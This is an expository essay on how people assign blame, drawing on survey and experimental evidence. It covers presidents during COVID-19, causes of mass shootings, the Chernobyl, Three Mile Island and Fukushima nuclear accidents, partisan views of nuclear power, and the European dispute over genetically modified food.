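Political scientists tested this explanation during the COVID-19 pandemic. In three experiments, they showed Americans either good or bad news about the pandemic, such as facts about cases, deaths and treatments. Democrats and Republicans changed their views of how well the country was doing by about the same amount. But while Donald Trump was president, Republicans held him more responsible after good news than after bad, and Democrats did the reverse. When Joe Biden was president, Democrats held him more responsible after good news, and Republicans held him more responsible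 after bad news.

In the two larger experiments, with 2,504 and 4,484 people, the researchers also measured how strongly each person identified with a party and how competent they thought the president was. Beliefs about competence predicted who credited or excused the president, even among people with equally strong party identities. Party identity predicted nothing further once the researchers accounted for those beliefs. In the third experiment, they also prompted some people to be accurate, which should weaken motivated reasoning, but the pattern stayed just as strong.

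This is fairly good evidence that people who blame the other party's president are applying what they already believe about that president. It is weaker evidence of how they formed those beliefs. In the experiment under Trump, party identity and belief in his competence correlated at 0.75, and party loyalty may have shaped that belief years earlier. Kahan made the same point about prior beliefs on gun control.

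### What people blame for mass shootings

In April 1999, two students at Columbine High School in Littleton, Colorado, killed thirteen people and then themselves. In the following weeks, Haider-Markel and Joslyn asked 490 adults in Kansas by telephone who or what was most to blame (*Gun Policy, Opinion, Tragedy, and Blame Attribution*, 2001). Some people heard only that question. Others were first told that "many people" blamed either weak gun control laws or violence in television shows, films and video games. People could answer in their own words, and these were the main answers.

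| Most to blame | Question alone | After hearing gun laws blamed | After hearing media violence blamed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parents or family | 40.5% | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| The shooters or mental illness | 17.6% | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| Violence in the media | 8.8% | 6.9% | 25.9% |
| Guns or weak gun control | 3.4% | 16.9% | 1.3% |

A single sentence made people five times as likely to blame guns or about three times as likely to blame the media, depending on its wording. Parents were still the most common answer in every group. Haider-Markel and Joslyn counted guns and weak gun laws as one answer, although blaming guns means blaming a technology, while blaming gun laws means blaming institutions. So the 16.9% who gave that answer may include many people who thought lawmakers had failed.

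Haider-Markel and Joslyn concluded that such sentences mostly influence people whose party already leans that way, with Democrats responding to the one about guns and Republicans to the one about the media. Their figures support this only weakly. In their model, the sentence about the media had about as large an effect on Democrats (0.78) as on Republicans (0.73), but the estimate for Democrats was less certain. The sentence about guns had twice as large an effect on Democrats (2.6) as on Republicans (1.3), but the margins of error were so wide that chance could easily explain the difference. Only about five people in the group that heard the question alone had blamed guns.

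More recent attempts to change what people blame have had less success. *Republican rhetoric on mass shootings does not change public opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment that Anil Menon, Isabel Perera and Colleen Barry ran on 3,000 American adults in the autumn of 2024. Some participants read about a fictional shooting that a Republican politician blamed on mental illness and violent criminals. This did not change what they thought caused gun violence, even though the Republicans among them were hearing from their own side. But more than 80% of participants who read no story already considered mental illness and violent criminals significant contributors, which left little room for an increase. *Pro-Gun Versus Gun Control Issue Positions* (Liu) reports an experiment on 486 adults in which news stories stressing individual responsibility made readers blame individuals more, but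 stories stressing structural causes did not reliably make them blame those causes more.

In a poll taken after the 2012 Sandy Hook Elementary School shooting, gun owners were much less likely than non-owners to blame gun violence on the availability of guns. *Gun Ownership and Self-Serving Attributions for Mass Shooting Tragedies* (Joslyn and Haider-Markel, 2017) analysed this and other polls taken after the shooting. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo gives the main figures in WKMS's *What Influences Attitudes Toward Gun Control Reform?* (2017). Respondents chose the primary cause of gun violence from three options. Among gun owners, 10% chose the availability of guns, 44.4% chose popular culture and 41.5% chose the way parents raise their children. Among non-owners, 35.8% chose availability and 37.6% chose popular culture.

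That question made people choose one cause. Joslyn and Haider-Markel also ran their own survey, in which people rated separately how much each cause was to blame, on a ten-point scale.

| Cause of mass shootings | Gun owners | Non-owners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shooter | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Parents | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Popular culture | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Availability of guns | 3.9 | 6.9 |

Non-owners blamed guns more than gun owners did, but the two groups agreed about everything else, including how much to blame the shooter. People can consistently blame guns more without blaming the shooter less if a harm has several necessary causes. A poll that allows only one answer would not show how much the two groups agreed.

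Democrats and Republicans also agree more about the causes of mass shootings than their politicians' statements suggest. *Americans agree more on mass shootings than politics makes it seem* (Densley, Pyrooz and Peterson, 2025) reports a January 2024 survey that asked 10,000 adults to rank the leading causes from a list of 14. Both parties had the same top five: mental illness, access to guns, hate or bias, traumatic childhoods and "evil personality". Democrats tended to rank access to guns higher, and Republicans put more weight on the shooter's individual problems.

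### "Guns don't kill people, people kill people"

Opponents of gun control often use this slogan, and Haider-Markel and Joslyn describe a version of it as the successful theme of a ballot campaign in Washington state. Written out as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. A gun does not kill anyone unless a person uses it.
2. So the person causes the death, and the gun does not.
3. Laws meant to prevent killings should target the cause.
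4. So they should target dangerous people and leave guns alone.

The first premise is true apart from a few accidents, but it shows only that a person is necessary for the killing, not that the gun is unnecessary. The second step follows only with an unstated premise, such as that a death has only one cause or that a thing which needs a user cannot be a cause, and either premise would also imply that hand grenades do not cause deaths.

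The second step may be about guilt, in which case it is true, because only people can be guilty of murder. But then the third step fails, because laws often prevent deaths by regulating things that can't be guilty. For example, many places require fences around swimming pools.

A better argument than the slogan is that a determined killer without a gun would find another weapon. As an invented example, suppose that 100 attackers a year each kill four people with guns, for a total of 400 deaths. Without guns, half of the attackers might give up and the other half might kill one person each, for a total of 50. Removing the guns would then prevent 350 of the 400 deaths, and removing the attackers would prevent all 400. But if every attacker would have killed just as many people some other way, removing the guns would not change the total. Which case is closer to the truth is a factual question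 that the slogan doesn't settle.

People who blame guns can make the same mistake in reverse. Because nobody can commit a mass shooting without a gun, they may conclude that guns are *the* cause and dismiss talk of mental illness or missed warnings as a distraction. But very few gun owners ever shoot anyone, so having a gun is not enough to cause a shooting. Densley and colleagues note that many attackers reveal their plans beforehand. A school that acted on such a warning might prevent an attack even if guns remained as easy to get.

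Some policies address both causes. "Red-flag" laws, for example, let a court temporarily take guns from someone it has good reason to think is dangerous. In the 2024 experiment, 77% of participants who read no story supported these laws.

### Why gun owners blame guns less

Joslyn and Haider-Markel attribute the difference between gun owners and non-owners to motivated reasoning. In their view, owners value guns both for practical purposes and as symbols, so they look for another explanation when a gunman kills people. The link between ownership and blame remained after they accounted for party, which suggests that partisanship doesn't fully explain it.

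The symbolic part of this explanation fits identity-protective reasoning, but the practical part is material interest. If the public blames guns, the government may restrict them, and owners could lose property, a sport or a means of defence. Someone who hunts alone and has no gun-owning friends has that interest but little group approval to lose, while someone who owns no gun but married into a family of hunters has little material interest but could lose the family's approval. Comparing people like these could separate the effects of interest and identity, which comparing all owners with all non-owners cannot do.

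Experience could also explain the difference between gun owners and non-owners. Lombrozo points out that gun owners probably know many other owners, almost none of whom will ever commit a mass shooting, so they constantly see that having a gun does not make someone a killer. Non-owners may think more about the fact that the killer needed a gun. Both observations are true. The belief could also come first, if people who think guns cause shootings are less likely to buy one.

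Beliefs about crime also seem to affect what people blame for mass shootings. *When mass shootings fail to change minds about the causes of violence* (2022) analyses surveys of 1,756 people after the Orlando shooting and 910 people after the El Paso shooting. Conservatives and gun owners were more likely to believe that widespread gun ownership reduces crime, and people who believed this blamed guns less for the shootings. If widespread gun ownership did reduce crime, it would be reasonable to doubt that the availability of guns was the main problem. But gun owners may have adopted that belief from other owners, or because it suited them.

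In Joslyn and Haider-Markel's data, gun owners blamed parents and popular culture as much as non-owners did. This is a small reason to doubt that owners were looking for something else to blame, since they should then have blamed both more than non-owners did. Their ratings of the shooter are less informative because, at 9.0 out of 10, they had little room to be higher.

### Choosing what to blame to suit a policy

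Some people start with a remedy and then choose a cause that fits it, though people usually talk as though they found the cause first. In a Gallup poll taken just after Columbine, 20% of Americans blamed the killers' parents or family, 2% blamed violent entertainment and 1% blamed guns. In Congress, Democrats mostly blamed weak gun laws, while Republicans mostly blamed violent entertainment. Haider-Markel and Joslyn suggest that politicians chose these causes because they already had proposals about guns and media violence. The House also passed three religious amendments meant to reduce school violence, which surprised a Family Research Council campaigner who had only hoped to start a discussion.

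Starting with the remedy can be sensible. A legislator who can tighten gun sales but doesn't know how to improve parenting may reasonably talk about guns, even while thinking that parents matter more. The mistake is to conclude that a cause mattered most because it is the one you can do something about.

Someone can make that mistake without any group to please. A person who thinks the constitution protects gun ownership has a reason to oppose gun laws however many deaths guns cause, and may find it more comfortable to believe that guns cause few. A person who disliked guns long before Columbine may be just as quick to blame them. In a single survey, either would look much like someone who had studied the causes before choosing a policy. Researchers could tell them apart by giving everyone the same account of a shooting but varying the proposed remedy. If people blamed guns less when the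 remedy was a ban than when it was a free gun safe, their policy views would be shaping whom or what they blamed.

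## Nuclear accidents: the operators, the designers or the technology

Supporters and opponents of a technology can draw opposite lessons from the same accident. In *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, Plous (1991) describes three studies in which both groups read identical accounts of a breakdown. Supporters noticed that the safeguards had worked and thought a catastrophe less likely than before, while opponents noticed that the breakdown had happened and thought a catastrophe more likely.

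This looks like biased assimilation, and it also counts as polarisation because the two sides moved further apart. But two unbiased people could respond in the same opposite ways. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is roughly the chance of a breakdown multiplied by the chance that the safeguards then fail. A breakdown that the safeguards contain should raise a person's estimate of the first chance and lower their estimate of the second, so its overall effect depends on which one they were less sure of.

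Two hypothetical engineers, Nora and Tom, both estimate a 3% yearly chance of a catastrophe at a plant. Nora knows how often the plant breaks down but not how good its safeguards are. Tom has tested the safeguards but doesn't know how often the plant breaks down.

| | Nora | Tom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a breakdown in a year | 10% | 5% or 15%, equally likely |
| Chance that the safeguards fail | 10% or 50%, equally likely | 30% |
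| Chance of a catastrophe in a year, before the breakdown | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Chance of a catastrophe in a year, after a contained breakdown | 2.4% | 3.8% |

Good safeguards contain a breakdown 90% of the time and bad ones 50% of the time, so Nora becomes 64% sure that the safeguards are good. Tom learns nothing about the safeguards. But a plant with a 15% chance of a breakdown each year is three times as likely to have one as a plant with a 5% chance, so he becomes 75% sure that this is the worse plant.

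Prior beliefs could therefore explain Plous's result, but only if supporters resembled Nora and opponents resembled Tom. Something closer to the reverse seems likely. An opponent of nuclear power probably doubts the safeguards and should be pleasantly surprised when they work, while a supporter probably thinks breakdowns are rare and should be unpleasantly surprised by one. With those beliefs, the same story would bring the two sides closer together. More likely, each side paid attention to the half of the story it liked, although opponents may also have thought that the safeguards worked only by luck. Neither explanation depends on group membership, since people also defend opinions that nobody around them shares.

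Psychologists have found a fairly simple way to reduce this bias. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research about whether it deters murder. Participants judged the research much more evenly when they were asked to consider, at each step, how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite. Asking them to be fair and unbiased helped little.

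The same question works for a near miss. If the safeguards had failed, Nora would have had to raise her estimate from 3% to 4.3%. A supporter who credits the design when the safeguards work, but would have blamed a careless operator if they had failed, is counting only the evidence for the design. Opponents can ask themselves what they conclude from a year without a breakdown. Tom's estimate should fall slightly after each such year, to 2.9% after the first. An opponent whose worry rises with every near miss and never falls in between is making the same mistake as that supporter.

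### How the official cause of Chernobyl changed

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a turbine test. That August, Soviet experts told a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna that the staff had broken a series of rules, in a combination so unlikely that nobody had planned for it. The IAEA's safety advisers, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), largely accepted this explanation in a 1986 report, INSAG-1. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7), their 1992 revision of that report, put much more weight on the reactor's design and on a weak safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry.

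Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so in this type of reactor more boiling could raise the power and cause still more boiling. The control rods, which should have stopped the reaction, had graphite attached below them. When operators inserted rods from their highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core and raised the power there, so the emergency shutdown may have set off the explosion.

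INSAG also found that several of the staff's supposed violations had not been violations.

| What INSAG said in 1986 | What INSAG said in 1992 |
| --- | --- |
| Staff ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | There was no such rule, though there should have been |
| Staff broke the rules by switching off the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer was allowed to authorise this, and did; it did not affect the accident |
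| An operator's error made the power plunge | The cause is unknown, and the control system may have been faulty |
| Staff blocked an automatic shutdown that "would have saved the reactor" | Normal procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Staff left too little control-rod capacity in the core | They did, but they probably did not know how little, or why it was so dangerous |

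Both accounts suited people with a stake in the outcome. Blaming the staff suited the reactor's designers and the Soviet officials who had approved it, especially since other reactors of the same type were still running. It also suited nuclear companies abroad, which could say that their own operators followed the rules. The later account suited the surviving staff, including Anatoly Dyatlov, a deputy chief engineer whom a Soviet court had sent to prison and who gave INSAG his own version of events. Nikolai Shteynberg, who led one of the two Soviet inquiries behind the revision, had worked at Chernobyl himself. But the later account also suited Western companies, because they did not use this type of reactor.

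These interests don't explain why INSAG changed its mind when it did. The change began in late 1986, when analysts outside the Soviet Union put the Soviet data into their own models. Some had trouble reproducing the speed of the power surge from boiling alone, so they looked for something else that could have added power and proposed the control rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987. Shteynberg's commission later reported that it was first observed in 1983, at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer had warned other plants and promised to change the rods, but never did.

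INSAG's mistake in 1986 seems to have had little to do with group loyalty. Its members had to rely on the Soviet experts for data, found their explanation plausible and, as they later admitted, "made no attempt to generate alternative scenarios". Material interest is enough to explain why the Soviet side preferred to blame careless operators, since its designers had left a known fault in more than a dozen reactors.

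In the revision, INSAG still called some of the operators' actions "most ill judged", though people sometimes say the revision cleared them. When the operators could not get the reactor up to the power the test required, they went ahead at 200 megawatts and changed the plan on the spot. INSAG-1 had blamed not only the operators but also a lack of "safety culture", a term it introduced.

Stopping the test or designing the reactor better would probably have prevented the accident, but a better design would do more to prevent future ones. INSAG pointed out that a failed pump or a burst fuel channel could have caused an almost identical accident, so much of the danger would have remained even if the operators had followed every rule. The Soviet authorities told INSAG that they had since made the reactors less sensitive to steam, sped up the emergency shutdown and made it harder for staff to bypass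 protection systems.

### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

American investigators had faced the same choice between blaming the operators and blaming the machine seven years earlier. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been signalled to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core then melted, though very little radiation escaped. The control panel had other faults too. Reason's *Who Caused Three Mile Island?* describes maintenance tags hanging from it that were large enough to hide other parts of the panel.

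President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It concluded that equipment failures had started the accident but that the operators' actions had made it serious. It described the fundamental problems as "people-related", by which it meant many more people than the operators. It criticised the operators' training, their written procedures, the layout of the control room, the companies that built and ran the plant and, above all, the attitudes of the federal regulator. *A Disastrous Non-Event*, a course page at Bowdoin College, recounts the commission's complaint that people had persistently assumed in the years before the accident that nuclear plants were safe enough.

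The commission also found a missed warning much like the one from Ignalina. In 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, so nothing serious happened. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors wrote a memo urging it to give operators clear new instructions, but the company had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident thirteen months later. The supporters of nuclear power in Plous's research would presumably have found the Ohio incident reassuring, but the engineer considered what would have happened at full power.

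The sociologist Charles Perrow thought the commission had drawn the wrong lesson. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that better training and management could not prevent such accidents, because they come from two features of the system itself. One is complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot see at the time. The other is tight coupling, meaning that one failure quickly leads to the next, leaving little chance for anyone to step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because he thought that in a system with both features, several small failures would eventually combine into a large one, even if this happened rarely.

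On this view, "operator error" often means a mistake that people can recognize only afterwards. The operators at Three Mile Island had to choose between several explanations of confusing readings, and their choice was judged a mistake once investigators knew that the valve had stuck open. Adding safety devices, such as that valve, may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest of the system.

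Perrow blamed the technology and concluded that nuclear power should be abandoned, but his argument depends on a claim about institutions. He argued that complexity requires operators who are free to think for themselves when something unexpected happens, that tight coupling requires operators who follow orders exactly, and that no organisation can have both. If he was right, people who blame the technology and people who blame the organisation are describing the same mismatch between the two, and they disagree mainly about which one people can change.

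The argument's weak point is that "sooner or later" could mean almost any length of time. If each of 400 reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of melting down in a given year, one will melt down about every 25 years. If the chance is 1 in a million, it will happen about every 2,500 years. Accidents are inevitable in both cases, but only the first gives much reason to abandon nuclear power. Other researchers found organisations that run aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are also complex and tightly coupled, with remarkably few accidents. They do so partly by letting junior staff take over decisions in an emergency, combining central and local control in a way Perrow thought impossible.

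Chernobyl also only partly fits the theory. The test, the low power and the unusual position of the rods interacted in a way the operators didn't understand. But the fault in the rods had been known for three years, and leaving it unfixed was an avoidable decision.

### How experts set Fukushima apart

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima plant, and three reactors melted down in a country famous for good engineering. Germany decided to close all of its reactors. But worldwide, the number of reactors planned, proposed or under construction rose from 547 before the accident to 558 a year later, even though the accident might have seemed to settle the matter in Perrow's favour. *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014), which gives these figures, asks how nuclear power kept its credibility in so many places.

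Downer argues that experts could always explain why the accident had little bearing on other reactors. Some said it was tolerable because the harm was smaller than people feared. Others gave three kinds of reasons why it would not happen again.

- The natural disaster was a freak event. Downer replies that geologists knew of a similar tsunami in the same area in the year 869, and that an earthquake had damaged another Japanese plant in 2007. Five months after Fukushima, an earthquake in Virginia exceeded what the designers of an American plant had planned for.
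- The people in charge were at fault. Japan's regulator belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had hidden safety problems. Downer replies that reporters and researchers have found errors and misconduct in every country that has both nuclear power and a free press.
- The reactor was old. The journalist George Monbiot called Fukushima "a crappy old plant" and pointed out that newer reactors nearby had survived. Downer devotes less space to this claim in itself than to the way that officials used it. One British civil servant wrote in an email that the government needed to present the events as part of the safety processes of a 1960s reactor.

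In most of these explanations, people defended a technology by blaming institutions, or by blaming one version of the technology. Governments on both sides of the Cold War had done the same. According to research that Downer cites, Soviet commentators said Three Mile Island could never have happened in the Soviet Union, because Western safety culture was inferior. After Chernobyl, Western experts said much the same about Soviet safety culture. Each side may have been right about the other's failings, but those failings were weak evidence that its own reactors were safe.

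Downer compares accidents to crimes. People can show how a particular crime might have been prevented without concluding that crime can be abolished. The comparison is a good reply to those who think that finding the cause of one accident proves the next is avoidable. It does not show that all countries or reactors are equally dangerous, because crime can persist everywhere and still be more common in some cities than in others.

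A second plant a few miles away, Fukushima Daini, offers a partial test of these explanations. It had the same owner and regulator and went through the same earthquake, but none of its reactors melted down, so bad management at TEPCO cannot be the whole explanation. Daini's reactors were newer, but the plant also faced a lower wave and kept one of its outside power lines, so the age of the reactors cannot be the whole explanation either. With a little less luck, Daini might have melted down too, and people could not then have cited it as evidence that newer reactors were safe.

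Explanations of why a nuclear accident abroad could not happen at home are more believable when the people giving them run checks that could prove them wrong. After Fukushima, a regulator could have said that its own plants were safe because their backup generators stood above any likely flood, then measured the generators' height and been prepared to close any plant that failed. It would then have been using the difference between the countries as evidence, whereas someone who names a difference without checking it has only found a reason to stop worrying.

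Downer thinks the evidence about complex systems is ambiguous enough for honest people to reach the conclusion their institutions need, so he doesn't accuse most of these experts of lying. This is close to identity-protective reasoning, but careers and budgets are also at stake, and experts who had spent years studying reactor safety had real prior beliefs to draw on.

### What the public made of Chernobyl and Fukushima

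Ordinary people have much less at stake, but many of them also kept their opinions. The psychologist Richard Eiser and colleagues surveyed 840 students in five countries for *Nuclear Attitudes after Chernobyl* (1990). In later work they argued that people had interpreted the accident through their existing beliefs, which limited its effect on their opinions. In an earlier study of people living near a British nuclear plant, those who favoured nuclear power were less likely to think Chernobyl catastrophic. Their support may have led them to play the accident down, or they may have had less reason to change their minds because they thought it less serious.

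Jones, Elgueta and Eiser (2015), in *Reconciling nuclear risk*, list four ways in which supporters can reconcile an accident with their support for nuclear power. They can call it rare, say it doesn't apply to their own country, stress the benefits of the technology or argue that the industry will become safer as a result. The experts in Downer's account mostly used the first two.

About a month after Fukushima, Jones and colleagues asked 140 people at the University of Sheffield to choose a mix of five sources to meet Britain's electricity demand. They chose about as much nuclear power as a different group had a year before the accident (p = 0.27). Supporters seemed to have kept their view mainly by stressing that Britain needed nuclear power. They may have been defending an opinion, but the argument is also reasonable, because nuclear plants supplied about 18% of British electricity and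 an accident in Japan did not reduce Britain's need for it. The study cannot show that individuals kept the same views, because the researchers compared two different groups, and the second consisted of volunteers who answered an email.

National polls suggest that the same accident can affect public opinion very differently across countries. After Fukushima, support for nuclear power collapsed in Japan, where people had new and direct evidence about their own reactors. Opposition also rose for a long time in Germany and Switzerland, but only modestly or briefly in Britain, France and Sweden. Germans were no closer to Fukushima than the French, but they had a large and long-established anti-nuclear movement, so more of them may have had a ready explanation of what the accident meant and a group that already believed it.

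### American opinion by party

De Kirby and Nordhaus (2022) report in *Nuclear Cognition* that 70–80% of Americans supported nuclear power in surveys before 1977–78, but fewer than 40% did in some surveys from the mid-to-late 1980s. They argue that political elites divided first, with egalitarians turning against nuclear power and people who favoured hierarchy and individualism supporting it, and that the public then followed their cues. The timing fits this explanation, but Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, falling oil prices and rising construction costs came in the same years. De Kirby and Nordhaus want more nuclear power, and their explanation suits people who hope to change opinion by persuading other elites, though that is no reason to think it false.

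They also argue that most people rarely think about nuclear power. In one survey, 56% of respondents thought it was at least a moderate cause of climate change, although reactors emit no greenhouse gases when they run. People who hold an opinion this loosely don't attach much of their identity to it, and might change it fairly easily.

Since 2020, support has grown among both Republicans and Democrats, but the gap between them has not clearly narrowed. The table shows the percentage of each party that agreed with four statements.

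| Statement | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favours the use of nuclear energy (Gallup) | 2009 | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| | 2022 | 60 | 39 | 21 |
| | 2023 | 62 | 46 | 16 |
| | 2025 | 74 | 46 | 28 |
| Favours more nuclear plants (Pew) | 2020 | 53 | 37 | 16 |
| | 2025 | 69 | 52 | 17 |
| Government should encourage nuclear power (Pew) | 2022 | 42 | 32 | 10 |
| | 2026 | 54 | 38 | 16 |
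| Country should put more emphasis on nuclear power (Gallup) | 2026 | 52 | 42 | 10 |

The figures for the first statement come from Gallup's *Americans' Support for Nuclear Energy Highest in a Decade* (2023), *Americans Divided on Nuclear Energy* (2022) and, for March 2025, *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* The Pew figures come from *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) and *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026). The last row is from Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026).

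The 28-point gap of 2025 and the 10-point gap of 2026 come from different questions, so comparing them doesn't show that the parties converged. People who like nuclear power can still think that the country should keep its present emphasis, and Gallup (2026) found that 33% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats chose that answer. Where pollsters repeated the same question, the results were mixed. On Gallup's question about emphasis, the gap narrowed after 2021 because Democrats gained 10 points while Republicans gained less. On its question about favouring nuclear energy, the gap shrank between 2022 and 2023 and then grew to 28 points. On Pew's two questions, the gap stayed about level or grew.

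Question wording can also remove the partisan gap. In ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), 84% of respondents in each party said it was important to use nuclear energy "together with wind and solar" for affordable electricity. Republicans could agree because they liked nuclear power, and Democrats because they liked wind and solar. In the same survey, 78% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats supported turning old coal plants into nuclear ones, but the question included the condition "if it could help provide cleaner and more reliable energy". By contrast, when Gallup asked about a nuclear plant in people's own area, 59% of Republicans were in favour and 59% of Democrats were against.

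Politicians' views on nuclear power have converged more than voters' have. President Biden put $6 billion into keeping reactors open in 2022, and President Trump issued four executive orders to expand nuclear power in 2025. In 2024, the Senate passed the ADVANCE Act, a law to speed up new reactors, and only Bernie Sanders and Ed Markey voted against it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear energy revival fueled by growing embrace by the Left*.

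The timing partly supports elite cues as an explanation. Democrats became more favourable between 2022 and 2023, while Biden was promoting nuclear power, and their support in Gallup's poll was the same in 2025 as in 2023. Republican support rose 12 points between 2023 and March 2025, and Trump was back in office by then. But he didn't sign the executive orders until that May, so they can't have caused the increase. Gallup's samples are also small. If a poll of 1,000 adults includes about 300 from each party, chance could move a party's figure by 8 points from one poll to the next. The Republican increase is therefore probably real. The Democrats' 7-point rise is doubtful on its own, but Pew's larger surveys also found a Democratic increase in the same year.

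Energy prices may also have increased support for nuclear power. Gallup has generally found more support when oil is expensive, and suggests that inflation since 2021 may have contributed. But the share of Americans who worried a great deal about energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, while support for nuclear power kept rising. Technology companies' need for electricity to run AI data centres may have given people a new reason to want more reactors.

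Climate change has probably affected attitudes to nuclear power too, but not in a simple way. In Pew's 2025 survey, 40% of those who wanted more nuclear plants said the main reason was that they are clean or low in carbon, while 44% of opponents mentioned safety. Yet in 2022, Gallup found that 34% of people who worried a great deal about climate change favoured nuclear energy, compared with 70% of those who worried little or not at all. Some of the most worried may have followed environmental groups they trusted. Others may take all environmental dangers seriously, including radioactive waste.

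Men and women differ more over nuclear power than the parties do. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 61% of men and 31% of women wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, a gap three times as wide as the one between the parties. Pew found a similar gap between men and women within both parties in 2025, so cues from party leaders can't explain it.

Americans are now less divided by party over nuclear power than over any other energy source that Gallup and Pew ask about, partly because they have become more divided over the others. In 2020, 65% of Republicans thought the country should give priority to renewable energy over fossil fuels. By 2026, 28% did, compared with 83% of Democrats. Republicans also became more likely to think that wind and solar power harm the environment, and their party's leaders turned against both, though no wind or solar farm had an accident anything like Chernobyl in those six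 years.

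## Genetically modified food: the crop, the company or the regulator

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have changed directly, often by adding a gene from another species. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996, and by 2001 GM varieties covered about two-thirds of the country's soya fields. During the same five years, European supermarkets took products with GM ingredients off their shelves and the European Union (EU) stopped approving new GM crops. Many Americans disliked GM food too, but Republicans and Democrats disliked it about equally, whereas they disagreed about nuclear power.

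### How GM food became a scandal in Europe

In March 1996, the British government announced that BSE ("mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease, had probably spread from cattle to people. For years, ministers had assured the public that British beef was safe. Two weeks after the announcement, the European Commission authorised imports of a soya bean that the American company Monsanto had genetically modified to survive the company's weedkiller. The first shipments arrived that November, mixed with ordinary soya, and Greenpeace launched a campaign against them across Europe.

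The British had not objected to GM food as such. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) describes a tomato paste made from GM tomatoes that two large British supermarkets were selling at the time. It was clearly labelled and sold well. But the soya went into many everyday products, and shoppers could not tell which.

The British dispute grew after August 1998, when the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that animal tests of GM potatoes had shown possible harm. The Royal Society later judged the experiments too flawed to support that conclusion. In June 1999, five EU governments called for a halt to new authorisations, though the EU had issued none since April 1998. By mid-July, after many calls from customers, three big British supermarkets had withdrawn every product with GM ingredients.

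Marris and colleagues think the United States had no comparable dispute because of regulation more than public opinion. American regulators mostly judged a GM plant by its properties, as they would any other plant, and required no special label. EU law required separate approval for GM products and, from 1997, labels on some GM foods. Americans therefore had fewer chances to notice GM food and no easy way to refuse it.

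### Unsafe food, damaged fields and powerful companies

People who oppose GM food may object that it is unsafe to eat, that the crops harm the environment, or that patents give seed companies too much power over farmers, and each objection needs different evidence.

The evidence strongly supports the safety of GM food. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, reviewed more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food for two decades, with those in western Europe, where they mostly had not. It found no differences in cancer, diabetes or food allergies that pointed to GM food as a cause. The World Health Organization has concluded that the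 GM foods on the market are unlikely to harm people's health.

That finding covers the foods on sale, not every plant that someone could make. In the 1990s, a seed company put a Brazil nut gene into soya, but dropped the project after tests showed that the beans could trigger reactions in people with nut allergies.

Environmental effects depend on the crop and how farmers use it. In British trials published in 2003, researchers compared GM and conventional crops in more than 200 fields. They found fewer weeds and insects among the GM beet and oilseed rape, but more among the GM maize. The differences came from the weedkillers farmers sprayed on each crop, not from the modified genes themselves. Someone could blame the plant for making a certain kind of spraying possible, or the rules for allowing it.

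People who object to the patents blame institutions. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that an Indiana farmer had infringed Monsanto's patent by growing new generations of its soya without permission. After a series of mergers, two companies now sell more than half of America's maize and soya seed. These concerns would matter just as much if GM food were perfectly safe, and might matter more, since farmers depend most on a supplier whose seed they cannot do without.

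Non-GM crops can be patented too, and some GM crops raise few worries about corporate power. In 1998, growers in Hawaii received free seed for a GM papaya that public researchers had made resistant to a virus that was destroying their orchards. The chemical company BASF has used conventional methods to develop crops that tolerate its weedkillers, and contracts often forbid farmers to save the seed. People who mainly object to corporate power should mind BASF's crops more than the papaya, while people who mainly fear modified genes should mind the papaya more. Asking about both would therefore tell a pollster more than asking only whether people support GM food.

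People may also argue about safety when patents bother them more. Marris and colleagues attended meetings run by scientists, officials and companies, where organisers regularly cut off political questions, saying "this is not the right place". If officials accept only a health risk as a reason to reject a crop, anyone who dislikes the company behind it has an incentive to look for a health risk.

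### What European focus groups worried about

Between September 1998 and the autumn of 1999, Marris and colleagues held 55 focus groups with 432 people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain for a project known as PABE. They recruited groups they expected to disagree, including churchgoers, unemployed people, parents of young children and people with scientific training. For the first half hour, participants discussed changes in food and farming, and the facilitator did not mention GM crops.

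To the researchers' surprise, the groups used much the same arguments in all five countries. The arguments also changed little over the year, though the public dispute became far more heated in Britain and France. Few participants were simply for or against GM food. One joked that it would be fine to try modifying tomatoes if they were about to die out. Participants asked who needed GM food, who would profit, who had tested it and who would be responsible if something went wrong.

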